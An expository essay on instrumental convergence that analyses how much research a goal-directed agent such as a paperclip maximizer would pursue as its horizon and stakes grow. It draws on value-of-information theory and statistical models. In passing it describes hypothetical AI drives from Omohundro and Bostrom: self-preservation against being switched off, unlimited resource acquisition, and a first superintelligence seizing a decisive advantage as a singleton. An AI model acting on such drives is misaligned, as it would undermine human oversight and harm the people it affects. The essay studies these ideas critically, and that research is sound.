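# How much knowledge long horizons and large stakes demand of any goal

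## What it means for a goal to demand knowledge

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reasons to pursue many of the same means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), building on earlier work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and both counted better knowledge and better technology among the shared means. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually do better if it understands how the world works, but this does not settle how much it needs to understand. It might learn enough in an afternoon or keep learning for a million years, and it might devote a trivial part of its resources to research or nearly all of them.

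The usual test case is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined artificial agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible. One view is that such an agent becomes a great scientist if it looks far enough ahead. LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizers* (2009), an entry from a community site on rationality and AI, describes a machine that keeps raising its own intelligence because a more intelligent machine makes more paperclips. The opposing view is that the agent soon knows enough, because paperclips are simple objects and an agent with a good way of making them has little reason to do anything else.

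*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, gives an example that fits both views. An agent wants to eat cheesecakes, weighted by how tasty they are, and has a billion galaxies to work with. It cannot calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try recipes out. It might spend its first million years using up one whole galaxy on trials, never making the same cheesecake twice, and exploring every technology with the slightest chance of helping. When further gains become negligible, it turns the remaining galaxies into copies of the best cheesecake it found. The figures are invented, but the agent in the story does far more science than humanity ever has, using one billionth of its galaxies. Someone who calls it a great scientist is counting the amount of research, while someone who says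 it soon knows enough is counting the research share, the fraction of its time or resources that goes to gaining knowledge. Much of the dispute goes away once each side says which of these it means.

### Goals, information and time

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. For the paperclip maximizer, making paperclips is a final goal and learning metallurgy is an instrumental one. Humans pursue knowledge for both reasons, since they enjoy finding things out and also find it useful. *If Anyone Builds It* separates the two, and points out that an agent with no feeling of curiosity could still seek useful knowledge by estimating what each piece of information is worth to it.

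The value of information is the expected value of deciding with a piece of information minus the expected value of deciding without it. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), a paper on agents for whom thinking takes effort, gives a small example. A stock yields 3 with probability two thirds and loses 4 with probability one third, while a bond yields 1 for certain. The stock is worth 2/3 on average, so an uninformed investor buys the bond and gets 1. An investor who could learn the outcome beforehand would buy the stock two thirds of the time and the bond otherwise, for an expected 7/3. The information is therefore worth 4/3. Because the investor learns the outcome for certain before choosing, this is the value of perfect information, and no study of the same question can be worth more.

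*On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two ways to measure the value of information, by the rise in expected utility or by the highest price the agent should pay. The two can differ when the agent dislikes risk, but they agree for an agent to which two paperclips are exactly twice as good as one.

The horizon is how far into the future outcomes count for the agent. Some tasks stop after a fixed number of steps. Others continue indefinitely, and the agent gives later payoffs less weight, multiplying it by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for each period of delay. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on training agents by reward, describes an agent with γ close to zero as short-sighted and one with γ close to one as valuing the future more strongly.

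One unit per period, starting now and continuing forever, has a discounted total of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) uses this number as the effective horizon, roughly the number of periods that matter to the agent. It is 10 periods at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Marcus Hutter, in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, instead counts the periods until half of the total weight has passed. At γ = 0.95 his measure gives about 13.5 periods, where 1/(1 − γ) gives 20, and he remarks that such an agent will not plan more than about 10 to 20 cycles ahead. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter derives the same weighting from a constant probability of surviving each cycle, so an agent that cares equally about all times but expects that someone may switch it off has reason to behave like an impatient one.

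The stakes of a decision are the total value that depends on it, often measured by the number of units or uses the agent will apply it to. Finding a recipe may take the same experiment whether the agent will make one cheesecake or a galaxy of them, but the stakes are very different.

### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent, one that has coherent probabilities, updates them by Bayes' rule, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Torsell (2024) sets out the proof in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. An agent that acts at once must choose the single act with the best average payoff over everything it thinks possible. An agent that first runs a free experiment can choose a separate act for each result. It could still ignore the result and do what it would have done without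 the experiment, so choosing the best act after each result must be at least as good on average. It is strictly better unless one act is best whatever the experiment finds.

*Don't Look Now*, by the philosophers Ahmed and Salow, compares choosing an act in light of an experiment's findings to setting taxes. A government that wants the highest total income may impose one tax regime on the whole country, or give each state the regime that suits it best. No state does worse under the second policy, so neither does the country. The states stand for the experiment's possible findings, and the tax regimes for the acts an agent can choose.

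Frank Ramsey proved the same result before Good did. His short note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), was published sixty years after his death. Torsell finds a closely related result in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

Good's theorem covers only free information, so it does not prove that every rational agent wants knowledge. Ahmed and Salow explain that information is free only if getting it takes no money or time and uses up no other opportunity, and that the theorem gives nobody a reason to have a tax return checked by every accountant in town. A paperclip maximizer that builds a particle accelerator uses steel that could have been paperclips, so the theorem has no bearing on whether it should build one.

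Even free information is certain to help only under further assumptions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the main ones: the agent's acts must not change the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, the agent must be consistent over time, and its starting probabilities must be well behaved. The paper also cites work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer on cases where other people's responses to information leave everyone worse off. Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger exception. An agent may glance at an unmarked dial with 60 positions, which it can read only to within one position either way. It may then pay 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the position is odd, or for a similar bet on even. Before looking, the agent gives each bet a 50% chance of winning, so it buys neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open.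 Two of the three are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. It loses in the same way wherever the hand is, so the free glance is certain to cost it 60 cents. The case depends on a disputed account of perception, on which one can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. Such exceptions matter most when an agent deals with others or perceives inexactly, and matter little for a lone agent that wants to know which alloy bends best.

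Good's agent also knows what it wants. London and Mohseni prove a similar result for agents who are unsure of their own values, showing that pausing to work out those values has positive expected utility under broad conditions. Their calculation, like Good's, leaves out anything the agent loses by pausing.

In the model that *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) uses, the agent picks an experiment and a rule for acting on each result to maximize expected payoff minus the cost of the experiment. If a finding costs c and could never change what the agent does, its net value is −c. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (2017) derives from this that an organism that gathers such information does worse than one that doesn't.

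*If Anyone Builds It* argues that even when an agent cannot foresee how a discovery will be useful, it can learn from experience which kinds of oddity are usually worth investigating. It might investigate every strange squawk from the bathroom, but discoloured patches of ground only when that takes little effort. This seems right, though such estimates are only as good as the past cases they are based on. The agent is also still weighing effort against expected benefit, which is different from wanting to know everything.

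### A choice between two methods

Suppose an agent must choose permanently between two ways of making paperclips. Method A yields 100 a period. Method B is untried and equally likely to yield 80 or 130 a period. Without study, the agent takes B because it averages 105. With perfect information, the agent takes B if B yields 130 and A if B yields 80, so it expects (130 + 100)/2 = 115. Perfect information is therefore worth 10 paperclips a period.

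A less reliable study is worth less, and may be worth nothing. Suppose a test is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not B is better than A. After a favourable result B is worth 120 on average, and after an unfavourable one the agent chooses A, which is worth 100. The test raises the agent's expected value from 105 to 110, so it is worth 5 a period. At 60 percent accuracy, B is still worth 100 after an unfavourable result, the same as A, so the test is worth nothing even though it carries information about B.

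If the chosen method runs forever, ten per period becomes 10/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.9, 1,000 at γ = 0.99 and 10,000 at γ = 0.999. If an agent uses the method in a thousand factories, the higher stakes multiply each figure by a thousand. These changes make the consequences larger without changing the facts about B.

But suppose B yields either 101 or 130. The agent is still uncertain about 29 paperclips a period, but B beats A in both cases. The agent would choose B whatever a study found, so the value of information is zero. Dividing zero by 1 − γ still gives zero, so the study isn't worth a single paperclip, however patient the agent is. The same is true if the agent already knows that B yields 130. A long horizon increases the value of information only when some finding could change the agent's choice.

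The value of research also depends on the choice being irrevocable. If the agent could switch methods after one period, it would start with B and go back to A if B turned out badly. It would then lose 20 in a single period with probability one half, so a perfect study beforehand would save it only 10 in total, at every discount factor. The long horizon still makes it valuable to learn about B, but the agent can do that by using B in ordinary production, so it has little reason to do research first.

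### Amount and share

The claim that any far-sighted agent would seek knowledge may mean one of three things, and each needs separate support. The weakest is that some knowledge is useful to almost any agent. This holds if almost any agent can obtain at least one finding that could change one of its choices, and gains more from the finding than it gives up to get it.

The two-method example only partly supports the stronger claim that an agent does more research as its stakes and horizon grow. In that example, the most the agent would spend on research grows without limit, but the amount it actually spends depends on how much the research takes. If a conclusive study of B takes 50, the agent with γ = 0.999 spends 50 and stops, although it would have spent up to 10,000. The amount of research keeps rising only if there are further questions worth answering or if spending more would get better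 answers.

The example counts against the strongest claim, that research takes a large share of the agent's resources. Suppose a conclusive study of B uses resources equal to 500 units of output.

| Discount factor | Expected total from B without study | Value of perfect information | Does the agent buy the study? | Cost as a share of that total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,050 | 100 | No | 0 |
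| 0.99 | 10,500 | 1,000 | Yes | 4.8% |
| 0.999 | 105,000 | 10,000 | Yes | 0.48% |

The agent does no research in the first row and some in the second, where it is more patient. In the third row it is more patient still and does the same amount of research, but the share is ten times smaller. The ceiling on research spending does not rise as a share of the expected total either, because the value of perfect information is 10/105 of that total, about 9.5 percent, at every discount factor.

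That ceiling is low only because the example uses modest numbers. Suppose method A still yields 100, but there are a thousand untried methods, one of which yields 100,000 while the rest yield nothing. A blind pick is worth 100 on average, the same as A. Knowing which method to pick is worth an extra 99,900 a period, hundreds of times what the agent could otherwise expect, so it could rationally put almost everything it has into the search before making any paperclips. Once it found the method, it would have nothing left to look for. The share of effort that goes to research therefore means little unless the period is stated. Research takes up nearly all of the cheesecake agent's first million years but almost none of its future as a whole.

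## The arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom

Omohundro and Bostrom both wanted to predict what a very capable machine would do without knowing its final goal. They looked for means that almost any goal would require, and found several reasons to seek knowledge. An agent might study its own code to run better, or study physics to build better factories. Whether such study is worthwhile depends partly on how long the agent cares about the benefits and how many resources it can apply them to, so it matters where each argument relies on a long future or large resources.

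### Omohundro on self-improvement

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) starts from a system that looks ahead, works out the consequences of its actions and takes those most likely to meet its goals. Its possible actions include changing its own software or hardware.

1. The agent takes the actions that it expects to serve its goals best, counting later consequences as well as immediate ones.
2. Some changes to its own software or physical structure would make it better at reaching those goals.
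3. Such a change goes on helping for the whole of the agent's future.
4. To find good changes and avoid harmful ones, the agent needs an accurate model of itself.
5. The agent therefore has a strong reason to study itself and to make the improvements it finds.

Omohundro writes that improvements can bring a system huge benefits "because they last forever". But the agent gains only from the part of that time it cares about. The same upgrade is worth a hundred times as much at a discount factor of 0.999 as at 0.9, although it works equally long. It is also worth less if the agent would have found a better design ten periods later anyway. The earlier upgrade then adds only ten periods of extra output, unless it also speeds up later discoveries.

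Harmful changes last too. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute talk on the paper, Omohundro points out that a modification that subtly altered an agent's goals could make it act badly, by its present standards, throughout its future. He therefore expects an agent to study itself in detail before it changes anything. Learning first is worth more when the agent cannot undo a mistake, as with the permanent choice between two production methods.

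None of the five steps accounts for the resources that self-study takes. In the talk, Omohundro says that a self-improving system will want to remove all its irrationalities if this does not take too many resources. The same condition should apply to self-study in general. If a study takes resources worth c, succeeds with probability p, and then permanently yields b more per period, it is worthwhile only when pb/(1 − γ) is greater than c. Omohundro gives reasons to think that b is above zero and that the benefit lasts, but he gives no values for p, b or c. Without them, it is hard to tell whether an agent would be "highly motivated", as he puts it, or only slightly. That depends on how much room for improvement the particular machine has, as well as on its having a goal and a long future.

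The argument is also mainly about self-knowledge, which is much narrower than science. An agent following it would study algorithms and how its own hardware works. It would study physics or chemistry only if it needed them to build itself a better body or computer.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests a felt urge. He says that people have no drive to fill out their tax returns, though nearly everyone in a modern society has good reason to do so. The difference matters for knowledge because an agent with an urge to learn might keep learning after the learning had stopped being useful, while an agent that learns for the sake of something else would stop.

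### Efficiency, acquisition and creativity

A broader argument appears in Omohundro's *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), which begins with physical resources.

1. Whatever an agent does uses space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do useful work.
2. The agent can meet its goals better if it has more of these resources.
3. It can also do better by using the resources it has more efficiently, or by finding new ways to turn them into what it values.
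4. The agent therefore has reason to pursue efficiency, acquisition and creativity.

Omohundro adds self-preservation, since a switched-off agent usually can't advance its goals. He states the second premise as a condition, applying the four drives to an agent "if its goals are improved by having more resources".

Efficiency leads to better algorithms and better data compression. It also gives agents a reason to build themselves out of atomically precise structures, and Omohundro expects this to push them to develop nanotechnology if it does not exist yet. An agent would then need to know natural science as well as itself. Creativity extends its knowledge further. In the abstract of *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), a longer paper behind the talk, Omohundro lists new concepts, theorems and devices among the results of creativity. In the talk he expects creativity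 to produce innovation particularly when an agent's goals are open-ended, which is a further assumption about the goal that many goals do not meet.

Omohundro mentions the horizon again when he discusses resource acquisition. He says a chess machine would want to build a spaceship because the resources are in space, "especially if their time horizon is very long". The example also depends on scale, since distant matter is valuable only to an agent that can use more than it could get at home. If a ship returns after 100 periods, it is worth launching only if it brings back nearly 38,000 times the resources put into it when the agent's discount factor is 0.9, but only 2.7 times at 0.99 and 1.1 times at 0.999. Patience therefore greatly affects whether the machine wants the ship, but the machine needs new science only if it does not already know how to build one.

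The 2007 talk also contains a rule that an agent could use to decide how much to learn, though Omohundro applies it to other things. A body has limited room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would help more than slightly larger lungs, the heart should take some of the lungs' space, until a little extra space would help equally in either place. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle and applies it to memory. An agent should keep a full record of what it learned about tigers, because that could save its life, but compress less important memories and forget experiences that will never recur. He values a memory only for how it helps future decisions, so even knowledge the agent already has is worth keeping only if it is useful enough to justify the space it takes up.

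By the same principle, an agent should move resources from production into research until one more unit would add as much in either use. That point depends on how quickly the returns to research fall, which Omohundro does not discuss.

### Bostrom on cognitive enhancement

In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom argues that because certain means would help with many goals, many agents are likely to pursue them. This follows only if the means are also worth what an agent must give up to get them. Bostrom recognizes this, and much of what he writes about knowledge and technology describes when an agent would not pursue them.

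His case for cognitive enhancement, by which he means improvements in rationality and intelligence, is short.

1. Better rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions.
2. Better decisions make the agent more likely to achieve its final goals.
3. Many kinds of information help in a similar way.
4. Many agents therefore have an instrumental reason to improve their thinking and to obtain many kinds of information.

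These premises do not include the length of an agent's horizon or the size of the stakes. They hold even for an agent with one small decision left to make, so they support little about how much knowledge a goal demands.

Bostrom sees no general reason for an agent to seek cognitive improvements that do not help with its goals, unless it values understanding for its own sake. He applies this even to logical consistency. If an agent's probabilities do not fit together, a bookmaker can offer it a set of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never bets, or does not expect to meet such a bookmaker, may lose little by leaving its beliefs as they are, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Omohundro, however, thinks a self-improving machine would look for every weakness that someone could exploit, including those that nobody exploits yet. He too makes an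 exception for repairs that would take too many resources, which narrows the disagreement.

Bostrom also says that an agent with reliable advice may need little intelligence or knowledge of its own, and may be indifferent to them. A paperclip maximizer, for example, could hire metallurgists instead of learning metallurgy. This reduces what the agent has to know, but someone must still have done the research. An agent that is far ahead of everyone else, or that needs to know something nobody has studied, would still have to do most of the research itself.

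An agent may also prefer to have less knowledge because acquiring it takes time and effort, and keeping it takes storage and processing. Bostrom's example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. The animal may still have most of its life ahead, but few of its remaining choices depend on complex information.

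Bostrom also allows that some goals involve not knowing certain facts, and that some agents benefit from ignorance because of commitments, signals or others' wishes. In a footnote, he warns that formal results like Good's assume that agents cannot observe each other's minds. If others can tell what an agent knows, its knowledge may change how they treat it.

Bostrom's strongest claim is about an agent that has "fairly unbounded" final goals and is in a position to become the first superintelligence. By becoming the first, it might gain a decisive advantage and shape the future of Earth-originating life and the accessible cosmic resources as it prefers. Bostrom writes that "at least in this special case", a rational agent would place a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement.

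The case includes both a long future and enormous stakes, so horizon and scale matter here. It also includes a race, and much of the benefit comes from winning it. An agent that has already won no longer has that reason to become more intelligent, though it may have others. Bostrom also places the high value on better thinking rather than on more knowledge. He claims only that agents will tend to value many kinds of information, and an agent that reasons better might need fewer experiments to reach the same conclusion. Even a very valuable improvement may not require many resources, since the agent uses only what it needs to find it.

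### Bostrom on technology and resources

Bostrom's argument for what he calls technological perfection is about a singleton, an agent that faces no significant rival and can set policy alone.

1. Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what an agent values.
2. Many different goals require physical construction or computation.
3. A singleton can use new technology as it likes, without opposition.
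4. For many technologies, the benefits to the singleton exceed the costs of obtaining them, learning to use them and fitting them in with everything else.
5. A singleton therefore has reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world.

Bostrom thinks these technologies would probably include molecular nanotechnology, or something better, and von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that repair and copy themselves. He restricts the argument to a singleton partly because technology can hurt some of the people it affects. The Luddite weavers who opposed mechanized looms may have been right that the looms would make their skills obsolete. So whether better technology is useful depends on whose goals it serves and in what society. A singleton avoids most of this difficulty because it decides how everyone uses the technology.

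The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and Bostrom lists reasons why it might fail for a particular technology. The singleton may foresee no use for the technology. Development may take more resources than the benefits justify, either because the technology will never suit the singleton's ends or because a very high discount rate strongly discourages the singleton from investing. Its final goal may forbid some lines of development. If it is unsure of its own stability, it may avoid technologies that would help rebels or make a collapse more destructive, as a world government might avoid easy ways of making weapons of mass destruction. An earlier commitment may still prevent it from developing a technology it now wants. Bostrom adds that a singleton lacks some of the reasons people have for developing technology now, such as arms races.

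He does not say what counts as a very high discount rate, and the threshold depends on the technology. If a technology returns 1 percent of its development cost in every period, it is worth developing only at a discount factor above 0.99. If it returns 0.01 percent, the discount factor must be above 0.9999. An agent with a discount factor of 0.999 would therefore develop the first technology but not the second.

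Stability and commitment limit knowledge in a different way. The singleton may avoid a technology precisely because it expects the technology to work very well. Patience would not remove these reasons and might strengthen them, since an agent that cares about the distant future has more to lose from a rebellion.

Bostrom's argument about resources runs as follows.

1. With mature technology, an agent can turn matter, space and energy to almost any purpose.
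2. Once an agent can build self-copying probes, a single successful launch could open up much of the observable universe, so additional resources cost very little.
3. An agent gains by acquiring resources whenever they cost less than they are worth to it, even if they are worth little.
4. A singleton with almost any final goal therefore has reason to acquire resources without limit.

In footnotes and asides, Bostrom extends this argument to agents with very modest goals and to agents that discount the future, but he starts with an agent that already has the technology to expand. He says that agents that would need many resources to expand "may often find it not cost-effective to invest any present resources" in increasing their holdings. Competition can have a similar effect, because a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach. For an agent that has not yet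 built a probe, the question is whether it would be worth doing the research needed to build one. That could take a great deal of research, but most of it only has to be done once. Copying a probe a billion times takes a lot of matter but hardly any new science, unless the agent encounters something along the way that the original design cannot handle.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) repeats these arguments almost word for word, including the restrictions on cognitive enhancement, the special case and the whole list of reasons for leaving a technology undeveloped. In a note, Bostrom adds that discovering the basic laws of physics and other fundamental facts about the world is a convergent instrumental goal, partly because new physical phenomena might make new technologies possible. This strengthens the thesis by extending it beyond engineering to fundamental research. But it leaves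 open how likely such a discovery is and how long an agent should keep looking for one, so the book is no more definite than the paper about the amount of research. Bostrom also warns that a superintelligence may find important instrumental reasons that people have missed, which makes its behaviour harder to predict.

### From some research to massive research

These texts give good grounds for thinking that a capable agent will usually have reason to learn something, but they don't establish how much. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the arguments of Omohundro, Bostrom and others intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and offer a formal model instead. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, challenges a similar use of instrumental convergence, the inference that agents with many different goals will seek power because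 it would be useful to them. The inference that agents will pursue knowledge on a huge scale because it is useful needs even more support, since it must also show how much knowledge they have reason to seek.

Salamon says in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique* that Omohundro's drive for resources is general but "sublinear", and so weaker than one might expect. She is describing agents for which a second galaxy is worth less than the first. Her co-author Shulman argues that, apart from a narrow class of exceptions, we should expect many different goals to produce this risk aversion about resources. If they are right, many agents also gain less than one might think from research that would bring them more resources.

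How much an agent spends on research depends on the returns to research, even if the agent always wants more. Suppose an agent has N units of resources, spends R of them on research, and puts the rest into production. Before any research, each unit in production yields one paperclip. In one world there is a single discovery, which costs 1,000 units and doubles the yield. In two other worlds the discoveries never run out, and every doubling of research raises the yield per unit by a fixed proportion, which is 7 percent in one world and 100 percent in the other. If the yield is proportional to Rᵃ, these correspond to a = 0.1 and a = 1. Total output is then proportional to (N − R) × Rᵃ, which is largest when the research share R/N equals a/(1 + a). The table shows how many units the agent would spend on research in each world, with the research share in brackets.

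| Returns to research | Agent with 1,500 units | Agent with 1 million | Agent with 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discovery, which doubles the yield | 0 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 1,000 (0.0001%) |
| Each doubling of research adds 7% to the yield | 136 (9.1%) | 90,909 (9.1%) | 91 million (9.1%) |
| Each doubling of research doubles the yield | 750 (50%) | 500,000 (50%) | 500 million (50%) |

All of these agents want as many paperclips as possible, and research can raise the yield in every row. The smallest agent ignores the single discovery because it would have only 500 units left to use it on. With a billion units, the best amount of research ranges from a thousand units to half a billion, and neither Omohundro nor Bostrom gives a reason to expect one row rather than another. Someone who predicts massive research must also claim that much remains to be discovered and that further discoveries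 will keep raising the yield enough to justify the research.

The time a discovery takes matters as well as the materials it uses. Suppose the discovery that doubles the yield uses no resources, but the agent can't start production until it has made the discovery. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 would wait at most 6 periods. At 0.99 it would wait up to 68 periods, and at 0.999 up to 692. A project that takes 500 periods is therefore worthwhile only for the most patient of the three, although the discovery would double the yield for all of them.

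Salamon describes an agent for which the added premises hold in an extreme form. It wants copies of a particular genome, up to a limit far beyond what the known universe could supply, and it gives a tiny probability, say 10⁻²⁰, to strange physics that would provide vastly more resources. If the possible gain is large enough to make up for the low probability, the agent puts everything it has into finding out whether that physics is real. Research on this massive scale depends on an almost unlimited goal, a possible discovery of astronomical value, and a willingness to act on very small probabilities. Even then, Salamon notes, the agent might do nearly as well with a small part of the universe, because an agent's ability to run physics experiments does not rise in proportion to how much of the universe it controls.

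## How the size of what is controlled changes the demand for evidence

The best amount of research depends on how quickly its returns fall, which Omohundro and Bostrom leave open. Economists and statisticians have worked out the answer in detail for one kind of learning, where an agent already has a list of options and wants evidence about which is best. Searching for options that nobody has thought of is a different problem, with different returns. In the models below, an agent with more at stake never gathers less evidence, but the size of the increase varies widely. If the stakes rise a thousandfold, the agent may want a few dozen more measurements, about thirty times as many, or in an extreme case a thousand times as many.

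### One finding, many uses

A method of making stronger steel is as effective on the millionth tonne as on the first. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) counted this among the features that make information awkward to buy and sell. He wrote that the use of information about production "need not depend on the rate of production", and that passing it on often costs very little. A producer therefore pays for a finding once and gains from it on every unit. This is why the discovery that doubled the yield was worth 1,000 units to a large agent but not to a small one.

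In Wilson's (1975) *Informational Economies of Scale*, the firm chooses its size as well as its information. Better information justifies a larger scale of operations, which in turn justifies better information. In his examples, this feedback means that no finite size is best, even though physical production has no economies of scale. An agent that cannot grow can still improve its information, but it has nothing more to apply it to. For an agent that can grow, knowledge and resources each make the other more valuable. The usual lists of instrumental goals tend to miss this connection because they treat the two separately.

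Arrow expected private firms to do too little research, partly because competitors can copy what a firm discovers. An agent that owns all the factories benefits from every use of a discovery, so it may spend more on research than competing firms would together.

The argument from scale depends on the same finding applying everywhere. One study of the best furnace temperature is enough for a thousand identical factories, but if each factory smelts a different ore, the agent may need a thousand studies. Its research then grows in proportion to its size and takes up the same share of its resources. A paperclip maximizer could avoid this by making its factories alike, but that option isn't open to an agent that wants to look after a thousand different ecosystems.

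### Telling a few possibilities apart

As an agent controls more, its demand for evidence grows most slowly when it has only a few distinct possibilities to tell apart. Suppose it must choose between two methods and knows that one yields exactly one more paperclip per use, but not which. It can measure the difference, which is either plus one or minus one, but each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 2.18. Each measurement uses up one paperclip, and the agent must order all its measurements at once. The chance of picking the wrong method falls exponentially with the number of measurements, because the noise averages out.

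Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, prove that this happens generally when there are finitely many actions and finitely many ways the world might be. After n independent signals, the agent's expected payoff falls short of what it would get with perfect information by about

kρⁿ/√n.

Here k depends on the agent's payoffs and initial beliefs, while ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower for better signals. For a test that is right with probability q, whichever possibility is true, ρ equals 2√(q(1 − q)). That gives 0.8 for a test that is right 80 percent of the time, 0.9 for 72 percent and 0.98 for 60 percent. Moscarini and Smith's exact formulas do not cover signals this simple, but the errors still shrink at the same exponential rate. The noisy measurements in the example also have a ρ of 0.9.

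The agent should keep buying signals until the next one adds less than its price p. Since the value of another signal shrinks roughly like ρⁿ, the agent stops when ρⁿ is about as small as p, which gives

n ≈ log p / log ρ.

Multiplying the stakes by V affects this decision like dividing the price by V, so it adds about log V / log(1/ρ) signals. Each thousandfold rise in stakes adds about 31 signals at ρ = 0.8, 66 at ρ = 0.9, and 340 at ρ = 0.98. The square root in the denominator makes the true increase slightly smaller. In the example, an agent that will use the chosen method a thousand times should buy 27 measurements, and one that will use it a million times should buy 87.

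When measurements take few resources, an agent wants fewer of them if each one is better. Better measurements are worth more in total, but they also settle the question sooner, so each additional one adds less. An agent with excellent instruments might therefore run very few experiments, even with a galaxy at stake.

The growth stays logarithmic for any finite number of possibilities. Moscarini and Smith show that with large samples almost all of the remaining risk comes from the two possibilities that are hardest to distinguish, so ρ for that pair determines how much evidence the agent needs. *Consumer Theory for Cheap Information* (Baker 2022) extends their result to agents that can use several kinds of experiment. When prices are low, the number of kinds such an agent uses in any substantial proportion is at most the number of pairs of possibilities, which is three when there are three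 possibilities. A larger budget buys more repetitions without requiring ever more kinds of experiment.

### Estimating a quantity

Many questions don't have a short list of possible answers. Suppose the agent has to set the temperature of its furnaces, and being off by one degree loses one paperclip per use, two degrees loses four, and so on with the square of the error. Each measurement of the best temperature has noise with standard deviation σ and costs c. If the agent uses the average of n measurements, its expected squared error is σ²/n. Over V uses, its total loss from error and measurement is

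Vσ²/n + cn.

Buying slightly more evidence changes this total at the rate −Vσ²/n² + c. The total is smallest where that rate is zero, so

n = σ√(V/c).

A thousandfold rise in the stakes now requires about 32 times as many measurements. At the best n, the paperclips used for measuring and the remaining expected loss from error both equal σ√(Vc). The table compares this problem, for σ = c = 1, with the choice between two methods. The figures in brackets give the paperclips used for measuring as a percentage of the number of uses.

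| Number of uses | Measurements for choosing between two methods | Measurements for setting the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) | 32 (3.2%) |
| 1 million | 87 (0.009%) | 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 1 billion | 150 (0.000015%) | 31,623 (0.003%) |
| 1 trillion | 214 (0.00000002%) | 1 million (0.0001%) |

Choosing the better of two methods and finding the best furnace temperature require about the same evidence for a thousand uses, but for a trillion uses the furnace problem requires almost five thousand times as much. After a few hundred measurements, the agent is practically certain which method is better, but it will never know the best temperature exactly, and over a trillion uses even tiny errors add up to a large loss.

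Baker proves that expected loss falls roughly as 1/n in a wide class of problems with a continuous unknown and a smooth loss. He also explains why Moscarini and Smith's result doesn't carry over to these problems. In their result, the pair of values that is hardest to tell apart sets the rate. But two temperatures can be arbitrarily close together, so ρ can be arbitrarily close to 1, and no pair is the hardest.

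Baker's result does not cover losses with a sharp corner at the right answer. If being off by two degrees is only twice as bad as being off by one, the expected loss falls as 1/√n, and by the same calculation the best n grows as the two-thirds power of V. A thousandfold rise in stakes then calls for a hundred times as much evidence. More generally, if the expected loss falls as 1/nᵇ, the best n grows as V to the power 1/(1 + b). That power is below one for any b above zero, so the share always falls as V rises, but it may fall slowly. At b = 0.1, a thousandfold rise in stakes calls for about 530 times as much evidence, which only roughly halves the share.

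Wilson's economies of scale appear in the furnace example too. The agent loses 2σ√(Vc) in total to measurement and the remaining error, or 2σ√(c/V) per use. If σ and c are both one, the loss per use is 0.063 paperclips for the agent with a thousand uses and 0.002 for the agent with a million, so the larger agent gets more out of each equally good furnace.

### Testing on part of the population

An agent can sometimes gather evidence as it produces, by trying two treatments on some of the units it controls. The drawback is that some units get the worse treatment. *Test & Roll* (Feit and Berman, 2019) studies this problem for marketers, who might send two versions of an email to part of a mailing list and then send the more successful one to everybody else.

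In their model there are N customers, of whom n receive each treatment in the test. The average profit from each treatment is uncertain, and before the test the marketer gives both averages the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. Profits from individual customers vary around the average with standard deviation s. A larger test makes the marketer more likely to choose the better treatment, but it leaves fewer customers to benefit from the choice. Feit and Berman find that the best size for each test group is

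n = √[(N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)²] − ¾(s/σ)².

This is never more than √N × s/(2σ), and comes close to it when the population is large. The table gives results for s/σ = 10, where individual customers differ ten times as much as the treatments are likely to. The last column compares the expected gain over picking a treatment at random with the gain from perfect information.

| Population | Units in the two test groups together | Share of population | Share of the possible gain |
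|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 30% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 57% |
| 10,000 | 861 | 8.6% | 82% |
| 1 million | 9,851 | 1.0% | 98% |
| 100 million | 99,850 | 0.1% | 99.8% |

The larger agent does far more testing but uses a smaller share of its population for it, and it gets closer to what it could have achieved with perfect information. The smallest agent uses nearly a third of its population for testing and still gets only a quarter of the possible gain.

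These sizes have little to do with the usual standards of scientific evidence. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size σ at the 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 3,140 units in all, whatever the size of the population. That is more than three times the size of the best test for a population of 10,000, but less than a third the size of the best test for a million. Feit and Berman examine website design, display advertising and catalogues, and find that the most profitable tests in all three are much smaller than conventional ones. For an agent with vast holdings, a conventional test could instead be too small to provide enough evidence.

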